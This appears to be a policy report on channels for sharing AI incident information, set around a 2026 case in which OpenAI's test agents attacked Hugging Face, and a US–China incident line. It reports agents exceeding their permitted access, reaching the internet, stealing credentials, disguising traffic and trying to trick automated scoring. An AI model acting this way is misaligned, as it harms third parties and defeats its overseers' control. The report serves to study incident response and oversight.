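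The members seem to have used the Forum against a common adversary in April. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum* relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect Chinese companies that copied their models. The copying method, called adversarial distillation, trains one model on the answers of a better one. Companies find this kind of sharing relatively easy because each gains and none has to admit a mistake.

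Later in the year the Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A common scale should help a company that receives a warning tell quickly whether it needs an immediate response. Executives from five members endorsed the method in the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Meta was the only member not to endorse it there, though it may simply not have supplied a quotation.

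All of this concerns technical knowledge that stays useful for weeks or months, whereas an incident notification has to reach a particular company within minutes or hours. The Forum's 2026 brief distinguishes continuous sharing from formal reports to an authority and from the response to an incident in progress, and it classes the agreement as continuous sharing. Nobody has publicly described a member using the channel to tell another company that an AI system had entered that company's computers.

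The law may also hold members back from sharing information. Meserole told a House of Representatives subcommittee that companies needed clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share, and on when the government might have to make public what they tell it voluntarily. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he argued for strengthening existing channels because building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. He runs one of those channels, so his position is unsurprising, but the histories of the other hosts support him on the value of established relationships.

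### Can the members' own body be neutral?

A host can be neutral even if an interested party pays for it. The two sides in Korea shared the cost of their neutral inspectors, and the FAA pays for the reporting system that pilots use to avoid its penalties. Pilots who report are protected because the FAA can't get their names from NASA, which runs the system.

The Forum's members have more control than that. They pay for the organisation, supervise its director and are themselves the companies whose failures it may have to handle. Suppose one member's AI agent damages another member's systems, and the first company asks the Forum not to tell the other four. The director would have to choose between two of his employers, and the other four might have good reasons to want the warning. Equal representation helps a little, since no company can run the Forum alone. It would help more if staff could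 warn members without asking the board, under rules the members had agreed before anyone knew whose failure would come first.

So the Forum can plausibly be neutral among its six members, but it is much harder to see it as neutral between a member and an outsider. An outsider has no vote, pays nothing and, under the 2025 agreement, receives nothing. The Forum has said since February 2026 that it intends to try sharing with other frontier AI companies, but in its May brief it still described this as future work.

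Many companies that might need a warning are not members. They include Nvidia, SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, and Hugging Face, whose platform distributes other developers' models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, all three companies joined a separate alliance of 37 companies that builds open-source security tools, Raj reported in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the alliance's founders. Microsoft is the only company in both groups, so it could pass messages between them, but it competes with members of each.

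Chinese developers are missing too, and the Forum would have trouble winning their confidence. Its members have used it to detect Chinese copying, and Meserole warned Congress that foreign rivals could use copied capabilities to target the United States. His concern may be justified, but a developer in Beijing still has good reason to expect that the Forum would share any failure it admitted with competitors, and perhaps with the US government.

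### What made the hosts legitimate

The FAA's experience is the best evidence that the body receiving reports should be separate from the one that punishes. The FAA promised leniency in 1975, but pilots had little trust in it and came forward only once NASA received the reports. The new system also had stronger confidentiality rules, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a promise of leniency is easier to trust when the agency making it never learns who reported.

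People probably still use the NASA system because of its record of discretion, though that record can't explain how the system began in 1976, when it had none. NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity, and one exposure could undo much of that trust. Technical competence also matters, because a retired captain who reads a confused account of a near miss can work out what went wrong and whom to warn. The reporter then sees some result from having owned up.

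CERT/CC earns trust with almost the opposite promise, telling everyone in advance that it will publish. This assures finders that it won't bury their discoveries and vendors that it won't publish without warning them. Its control over publication would be dangerous if it were incompetent, because a mistaken notice could damage an innocent company and lead vendors to ignore the next notice.

This method would work badly for some of what AI developers need to share. A software flaw becomes mostly harmless once users install the fix, but a technique for getting a model to help with a biological weapon may work on several models and remain dangerous for years. A responsible host would not publish such a technique after 45 days. It could instead publish that a company had received a warning and not answered, which would embarrass the company without revealing the technique.

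The Forum's legitimacy rests mainly on its members' expertise and on legal terms that few outsiders have seen. It imposes no penalties, which is an advantage it could lose. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan to model the authority on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine and expel its members. If the new authority gains similar powers and also receives confidential warnings, developers will have the same reason to keep quiet that pilots had in 1975.

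## AI agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026: who told whom, and when

The Frontier Model Forum was set up to pass on knowledge that stays useful for weeks, but in 2026 developers also had to tell other organisations that AI agents had entered those organisations' computers. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. In the best-documented case, OpenAI did not discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until it contacted the company about stolen credentials.

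### Nine days in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on its own systems, with some safeguards switched off to measure the agents' full ability. The agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. The table combines the timeline in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and later accounts. Times are in UTC.

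| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and tell its maker, JFrog, about the flaw |
| 11–13 July | Detects the attack and cuts off the agents' access | Has not noticed the attack |
| 16 July | Announces the attack, which it has already reported to law enforcement | Learns of the attack from the announcement |
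| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | Receives an alert at 12:03 about agents in its own systems and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced two of the credentials | Reports stolen credentials to Hugging Face and realises that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | | Announces its responsibility |

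It is unclear when Hugging Face noticed the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests it detected the attack on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. Both dates may be partly right, because noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) explains that several security tools picked up signs of the attack at the time, but the company did not connect them or treat them as serious enough. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

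OpenAI had earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. The on-call staff who investigated the alert of 27 June also found agents using such a board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the board meant. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face.

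### The call that connected the two investigations

The date of the companies' first contact about the attack is disputed. OpenAI dates its customer enquiry to 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists it under 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. But Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that four people, including Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, told Reuters the companies did not communicate until 20 July. The enquiry may have gone to a customer support address and never reached Wolf, or he may not have counted it as contact about the incident. Either way, it did not lead the companies to compare evidence.

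On 20 July, OpenAI was investigating the previous day's alert about agents attacking its own systems, which had no obvious connection with Hugging Face. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored on another company's service, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after it was attacked. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

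In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity inside OpenAI, but the August report shows that OpenAI needed Hugging Face's answer to connect it to the attack.

Outside investigators have not checked most of this sequence. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published jointly on 26 August by the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) confirm that the attack on Hugging Face took off on 11 July and estimate that about 700 agents joined in. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, and they had not seen its report before publication, so we have only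 OpenAI's word for the alert of 19 July and the earlier warnings. The date of 20 July is better established, because people at Hugging Face gave it too.

### Telling the other companies

On 28 July, eight days after learning that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said that they had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack. The agents had relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. OpenAI promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly.

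Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, confirmed the same day that the agents had broken into a customer's assets. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first ran commands there on 9 July. Cases like this need more than one message because the developer may know only which service its agents entered, and the service then has to find the customer.

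OpenAI was much quicker with JFrog. It found the takeover of the internal service on 5 July and reported the flaw to JFrog the next day. Reporting a software flaw to its maker is an established routine, but telling a company that an AI agent has been inside its systems is newer, and staff may have to work out who should send the message and who should receive it. OpenAI now plans to settle in advance who makes decisions about notifying affected parties.

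### Longer delays elsewhere

Other incidents in 2026 took much longer to become public. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Agents from Anthropic and Google also entered other organisations' systems.

| Developer | Intrusion | Next dated step | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | From 11 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face on 20 July | 9 days |
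| OpenAI (Medicare portal) | 18 June | The Australian government learns of it on 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic | From April | Anthropic discloses the breaches on 30 July | 91 to 120 days from the first |
| Google | During a test in May | Google confirms the intrusions in September | 93 to 152 days |

The ranges for Anthropic and Google allow for any day in the months given. Both are measured to a public statement, and a developer may tell its victims privately earlier, so these two rows are not directly comparable with the first two.

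Only the Hugging Face case can be divided into stages. Hugging Face detected the attack within about two days. OpenAI received the alert that started its investigation on the eighth day, then identified its agents and notified Hugging Face on the ninth. Without a similar breakdown of the 84 days in the Medicare case, it is unclear how much time a channel could have saved. As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI took 80 days to notice the intrusion and four to find the right official, a channel could have saved at most four days. If it noticed after four days and spent 80 deciding what to say, a channel with an agreed deadline might have saved most of those 80 days.

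Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. The timing may be a coincidence, but one developer's admission gives the others a good reason to search their own logs.

### Which delays a channel could shorten

The nine days in July fall into three parts. For the first two days, the attack was continuing and OpenAI had not noticed it. For the next three, Hugging Face had stopped the attack but not announced it. For the last four, the attack was public, and OpenAI saw itself as a customer who might have been affected. A liaison channel could have shortened the last two parts, by at most seven days in total.

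The evidence for a match probably existed well before 20 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face says it retrieved some of the agents' own logs while stopping the intrusion. By 16 July it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. It may therefore have had the name of the OpenAI server when it announced that it did not know which model was behind the attack. The name might have meant little to Hugging Face's staff, but someone at OpenAI would probably have recognised it quickly.

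Hugging Face had reasons to be careful about sharing such evidence. It didn't know which developer's model was involved, and a message to all of them could have alerted the attacker. The logs also contained live credentials, which Hugging Face was glad to have kept on its own machines. A neutral host could have asked each developer to check a few server names without passing on the rest of the logs.

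Earlier contact might have protected OpenAI, though not Hugging Face, because the attack on Hugging Face was over by 13 July. The alert of 19 July came during an attack on OpenAI's own systems. That same day, agents in another test used material left over from the earlier activity to regain control of part of those systems. If OpenAI had learned on 14 July what its agents had done, it would probably have stopped the tests and removed that material.

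A channel could also have helped Hugging Face analyse the attack. The company first tried commercial AI models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026) identifies them as Anthropic's models in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face then used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run itself. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted cyber defenders only after the two companies had connected their investigations. A contact at OpenAI or Anthropic might have arranged such access while Hugging Face was still analysing the attack.

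But the biggest failure was inside OpenAI. It had seen agents reach the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI could not have sent a warning through a liaison channel without first recognising that one was needed. People familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters, according to CTech, that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that staff struggle to monitor all the data in real time. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Better monitoring and clearer rules for stopping a test would have helped more than a faster way to contact Hugging Face.

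A channel also cannot make a developer disclose an incident if it prefers to wait. OpenAI does not seem to have waited in July, since it contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials and told the public the next day. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to law enforcement, so silence would have been risky. When a victim has noticed nothing, the developer may be the only one who knows, and silence is much less risky for it.

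### How a victim could blame the wrong party

People at OpenAI had started a test, but nobody there had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Until 20 July, however, Hugging Face thought that somebody had sent them. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company had probably caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop", Fortune (2026) reported that day.

His assumption was reasonable, because the agents stole credentials, copied private source code, disguised much of their traffic and worked through other people's accounts, as a spy or a criminal might. Some details suggested otherwise. Wolf noticed that the intruder was looking through cybersecurity datasets rather than for anything a human attacker could sell. Another employee, Adrien Carreira, noted that the agents only simulated every destructive command they sent to the company's cloud systems. But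 an intelligence service might also want cybersecurity data and avoid causing damage.

Hugging Face might also have accused an innocent company, either Modal or one of its customers, if it had looked no further than the machine the attack came from. The agents had attacked from software that a Modal customer was running on Modal's platform. On 29 July Hugging Face updated its account to clarify that Modal's own infrastructure had not been compromised, Forlini reports.

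If Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an OpenAI server was involved, the statement would have been true, but many readers would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was stealing from another AI company. OpenAI's enquiry about its own data the next day might then have looked like an attempt to find out how much Hugging Face knew.

The risk is greater across borders. Schneier thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. In Schneier's scenario, with the same dates, American officials would have had at least four days to consider a Chinese attack on an American company before anyone in China realised what had happened. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

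OpenAI's message was easier to believe than a bare claim that the attack was an accident, because it named credentials that Hugging Face knew the attacker had taken and because the admission exposed OpenAI to legal trouble. Schneier asked why the authorities were not prosecuting OpenAI under American computer crime law. The credentials proved only that the agents were OpenAI's, so Hugging Face had to judge the company's intentions in other ways. Delangue said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

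The independent investigation provided better evidence of what the agents were trying to do, but it came out 37 days after the call. Both companies had said in July that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could trick it. The early mistake did no obvious harm between two cooperating companies. Between hostile governments, a wrong first explanation could look like a lie, so an early notice is safer if it gives the times, systems and credentials involved but doesn't state a motive until somebody has read the logs.

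## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI. Two months later there was no public sign that the channel was working.

### What the two governments announced

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side of the talks. On 20 September he met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan and proposed a system for AI incident alerts. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out export controls on chips. The next day, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed on an "incident line" and would then discuss protocols, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Bessent hoped that they could agree on the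 main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and hackers who work for no state.

Each government announced the result in its own words, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
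| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence." The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use this name, but the Chinese text kept the usual term. The difference in terms does no more harm than the competing names for the boundary line in Georgia.

China's Commerce Ministry placed the dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, with He and Bessent in charge. It said they had already held the first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". None of these announcements specifies which line the two countries would use to report a military drone that its operators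 could no longer control.

### The November round

On 10 November Bessent described the plan to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The dialogue would continue at a meeting in Shenzhen the following week.

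Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

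The leaders discussed AI in November, but it is unclear whether Bessent and He held a second session of their dialogue. Published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't mention one, and they report no decision about the channel. A new trade body met by video on 13 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments would probably also have announced anything settled in an AI session.

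### What would count as an incident?

The White House did not define an incident, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody has explained what a notification would contain. As of 17 November, public statements had not named the channel's staff or described what would follow an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). The governments have not announced a start date either.

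The trigger matters most because it determines how often anyone uses the line. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh (2026) similarly count an event as an incident only if it endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response.

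The 2026 incidents show how much these thresholds differ. If Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal had been in China, Triolo's threshold would have covered both intrusions. Chan's probably would have covered neither, since the agents read and copied data but did not shut anything down. A high threshold spares officials a stream of minor notices, but it could leave the line unused for years, so the people who received the first real message would never have handled one. Setting a low threshold for routine notices and a higher one for waking a senior official would avoid both problems.

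### Calls that China did not answer

Observers doubt the channel mainly because China has ignored earlier ones. The two capitals have had a hotline since 1998, and their defence ministries have had their own since 2008. Elmgren and Koh, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, list four failures.

| Year | Crisis | What happened on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the hotline go unanswered |
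| 2001 | An American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan Island | Calls on the hotline go unanswered |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | China leaves the defence link dormant |
| 2023 | A Chinese balloon crosses the United States | China leaves the defence link dormant |

The Belgrade bombing is the closest of these to an AI accident. The United States said it had hit the embassy by mistake, which is the kind of message an incident channel is meant to deliver.

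The usual explanation is that Beijing treats contact as a favour it can withdraw. After Pelosi's visit, China cancelled several military dialogues in retaliation, and Elmgren and Koh argue that this made the defence link unusable, although China had not formally suspended it. When American aircraft shot down the balloon, China's defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Some American analysts think instead that Chinese officers cannot speak until the party leadership has agreed on a position. Others say China worries that crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near its coast.

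If officers lack authority, the two governments could let technical staff exchange basic facts about an AI incident without political clearance. The seat-belt worry should be weaker with AI, because Chinese companies also run AI agents and may one day need to explain an accident of their own. Withdrawal as punishment is the hardest problem to fix, since an AI incident could easily happen while the channel is suspended over an unrelated dispute.

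The public record may also make China look less responsive than it is. As Ruhl points out, governments classify most crisis communications, so a refused call that Washington complains about is more likely to become known than a successful one. He cites reports that in 2020 the top American general used the defence link to assure his Chinese counterpart that no surprise attack was coming.

The defence link would be slow even if both sides were willing to use it. A call needs 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, so a call requested at the start might have taken place as the attack ended.

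### The maritime meetings

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 has a better record. Officers from the two countries' navies and air forces meet regularly under it to discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren use the agreement as a model in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS paper. They argue that the United States and China can keep a dialogue going if its meetings are regular, its scope is narrow, and both sides benefit.

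The agreement is only a partial counter-example. It was already in force when the aircraft collided in 2001, although officers later met under it to discuss the collision. China also cancelled meetings under the agreement in 2022, as part of its response to Pelosi's visit, but they resumed in 2024. The agreement's strength is that its meetings can take up the same agenda after a two-year gap, whereas a hotline is useless if nobody answers it during a crisis.

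But officials can't use such meetings to explain an incident while it is happening. A regular AI dialogue could still support an incident line by giving the line's staff definitions to apply and small tasks to carry out. The Ergneti meetings seem to support the hotline in Georgia in this way.

### Three designs

The published proposals differ in how much new machinery they need.

| | Ruhl | Godek and Elmgren | Elmgren and Koh |
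|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A new hotline, or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing ones | A standing dialogue with specialist subgroups | A voluntary notification channel |
| Scope | Civilian and military AI | Civilian and military AI | Shared risks such as malfunction, theft and loss of control |
| Participants | Leaders and armed forces | Technical officials, industry and cybersecurity representatives | Civilian agencies |
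| Between crises | A shared habit of using hotlines | Regular meetings and exchanges of information | Routine exchanges that keep the line in practice |

Using existing lines would be quickest. Ruhl compares this to a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to use their hotline to communicate about nuclear accidents. He suggests that an AI version could also require notice of large training runs and of new military systems that use AI. But the history of the existing lines would affect their use for AI incidents, and Elmgren and Koh object that the people who answer them lack the expertise to judge such incidents.

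Participants in Godek and Elmgren's dialogue would agree on definitions, share information routinely, write the notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Adapted versions of the existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world. The two IAPS designs share an author and fit together fairly well, since the channel would follow the procedures written in the dialogue.

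Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies in charge because military contacts are often the first to suffer when relations worsen. In their example, the State Department would run the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers. They suggest that the Foreign Ministry run the Chinese side together with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. The State Department already has experience with this kind of work because it runs the American side of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

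The governments have so far kept the dialogue civilian but put trade negotiators in charge. The negotiators have direct access to both leaders, which helps to get an agreement started. They also spend much of their time bargaining, so a dispute over tariffs could easily spread to the AI talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders' meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate. The meeting still took place, which is mildly encouraging. A safer arrangement would keep Bessent and He in charge of the dialogue but give the incident line to technical agencies, with a written rule that the line stays open whatever happens to trade.

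### Why companies have to report first

A government can pass on information about an AI incident only if it knows about it, and private companies run most of the systems that could cause one. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They could then agree on a threshold and assign technical staff.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer notices half of the cases in which its agents enter systems in the other country and tells its own government about a quarter of those. If the government passes on half of these reports, the other government learns of about 6 percent of the intrusions. A law that raised the developer's reporting rate to 90 percent would increase that share to about 22 percent. Without the law, the share would reach only 12.5 percent even if the government passed on every report.

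Poor reporting can also make honest officials look like liars. If the July attack had hit a Chinese company and Beijing had asked Washington about it on 16 July, American officials could truthfully have replied that they knew of no American model involved, because OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July. After that, their answer would have looked like a cover-up. It would have been safer to say that they were asking the developers and to name a time for the next call, as officers on the hotline in Georgia are supposed to do.

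Both governments have begun to build parts of such a system. CAISI has agreements to evaluate the major American developers' models before release, and the Cyberspace Administration oversees security assessments of Chinese models. China's national emergency plan of 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But testing a model before release does not oblige its developer to report accidents, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. Elmgren and Koh call incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries. They would start on the channel anyway, because negotiating it will take time and the risks are growing quickly. That seems right, provided both sides understand that an incident may have occurred even if neither has reported one.

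### How much will either side share?

A useful notice may have to describe what a model did and which flaw it used. A rival could use this information to estimate how advanced the model is or to exploit the flaw against other targets. Triolo thinks that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Given their wider relationship, Washington and Beijing have little reason to be generous. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said September's limited results might be close to the most that the relationship allows. He thinks China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent called an American lead the best defence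 against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. A Chinese official who reads that may expect Washington to use any admission as evidence for tighter controls.

To lower the stakes, Elmgren and Koh would have their channel carry technical facts but no intelligence or accusations about who was responsible. Clearly hostile acts by a state would be handled elsewhere. They acknowledge an American worry that China may seek concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. They reply that neither side has a reason to make such demands if both think they need the channel. They see signs that both do, including Xi's repeated calls for systems to warn of technological loss of control.

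Keeping hostile acts out of the channel is harder than this suggests. The government whose company caused an accident may know that it was an accident, but the victim usually doesn't. For the first week, Hugging Face believed that people had directed the attack. A victim's government would therefore need a way to ask about a suspicious intrusion without the question counting as an accusation. It could send a list of servers and times and ask whether any developer recognised them.

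Each side will probably be most forthcoming when it expects the other to find out anyway. Such a notice can still prevent a wrong guess about motive. But if an agent enters a foreign network undetected, the agent's home government would have to volunteer an embarrassing fact to a competitor. A voluntary channel gives it little reason to do so, apart from the hope that the other side will do the same later.

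### Would a neutral host help?

The United States and China recognise each other and have embassies in each other's capitals, so they can sign an agreement with each other without a host. A host would also add a step to messages that may have to arrive within minutes, and it would learn about weaknesses that both governments want to keep secret. Elmgren and Koh recommend a bilateral channel partly because more participants would bring competing agendas.

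The two governments would also disagree about the host. After the summit, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said Beijing wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Washington would probably see a UN host as a step toward global governance.

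Even so, a host could help with two of the channel's weaknesses. It could privately compare server names or stolen credentials from both sides and report only a match. It could also maintain some contact when one side stopped answering the other. In April 2026, Iran kept talking to third countries after it had cut off contact with the American negotiators. In a similar situation, China might be more willing to talk to a neutral host than to Washington, although it could refuse to talk to the host too.

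A host that worked only as a backup would not delay ordinary messages or see most of them. It would still need technical staff whom both governments trusted, and the governments would have to choose the host before a dispute began. Elmgren and Koh leave room for wider participation later, once the direct channel has been in use long enough to show that it works.

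## How a channel among AI developers could be organised

The US and Chinese governments can warn each other only about AI accidents that a company has noticed and reported. A direct line would let developers warn each other without going through the governments. They could also use it to warn companies like Hugging Face, which had no reason to expect a developer's agents in its systems.

No published proposal seems to describe such a line in full, but several cover parts of it. The closest is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft from members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, the open-source security group that Nvidia and others formed after the attack on Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a neutral body that would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, have affected organisations notified and turn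 recurring failures into guidance. It cites NASA's reporting scheme for pilots as a precedent. Like that scheme, SAFE would mainly receive reports, but a company under attack also needs someone it can phone at any hour.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and lists seven choices to make when designing any reporting system, including who sends and receives reports, whether near misses count and whether reporters stay anonymous. AI developers setting up a liaison channel face most of the same choices, and must also decide how fast people have to answer.

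In the design below, ideas with a named source come from published work. The host ratings, severity levels, response times and replay of the July attack are an untested synthesis of that work and the record of older channels.

### Choosing the host

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) call for companies to build emergency channels into their industry associations, and for governments to give AI safety institutes a formal role in crises. They expect multilateral forums to be too slow in an emergency but useful beforehand for agreeing on terms. The table compares these three kinds of host with two others.

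| Host | Trust from rivals | Access for Chinese developers | Speed | Legal exposure | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | High among members, low outside | Poor while its members are all American | Fast, because staff already know each other | High, because rivals control the body they meet in | Members' fees |
| University coordination centre | Fairly high once it has a record of discretion | Depends on its country and its sponsors | Fast if it staffs a desk at all hours | Courts can demand its records | Grants and contracts, often from one government |
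| Government AI institute | Mixed, because companies may fear the regulator | Very poor if the institute is American | Fast with developers it already works with | Low on competition law, but admissions reach the state | Taxes |
| Neutral state, such as Switzerland or Singapore | Fairly high | Good | Slow until it hires technical staff | Moderate, and its own law could protect the records | Its national budget |
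| International organisation | Fairly high in principle | Good | Slow | Low, because it usually has legal immunity | Member states, which must keep agreeing to pay |

Wilkinson and colleagues point out that agreements with frontier developers give government institutes access that other institutions lack. But governments may want to use what they learn. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that the agency could then investigate the model and order every relevant developer to improve its security. Such powers may be sensible, but a developer that expects them will choose its words carefully, as pilots did when they reported to the Federal Aviation Administration. A government institute is therefore better suited to receiving legally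 required reports than to hosting a confidential line.

The best host is probably a university coordination centre in a neutral country. The centre's engineers would run the desk, and the country would provide premises, some of the funding and legal protection for the records. CERT/CC, which coordinates warnings about software flaws, shows that a university can do this kind of work for competing companies, but its past funding from the US Defense Department would put off Chinese developers. The engineers would also need new skills. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) notes that an AI system's failures are closely tied to its operating context, data and model components, which makes the cause hard to find.

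Keeping one engineer awake at the desk at all hours takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person covers about 34 of them after leave and training. Two engineers per shift would therefore take ten people and, at an assumed $250,000 each, cost $2.5 million a year, not far below the Frontier Model Forum's revenue for 2025. The EU's hotline in Georgia is much cheaper because two officers take turns carrying the phone. An AI host could start the same way, with one engineer on call and a second who can be woken for urgent cases.

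A new centre would also start without a reputation. The Forum could run a temporary line for its six members, since they already have an agreement to share information. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a standards authority without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, but that authority would be a poor host if it could punish members.

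### Who takes part

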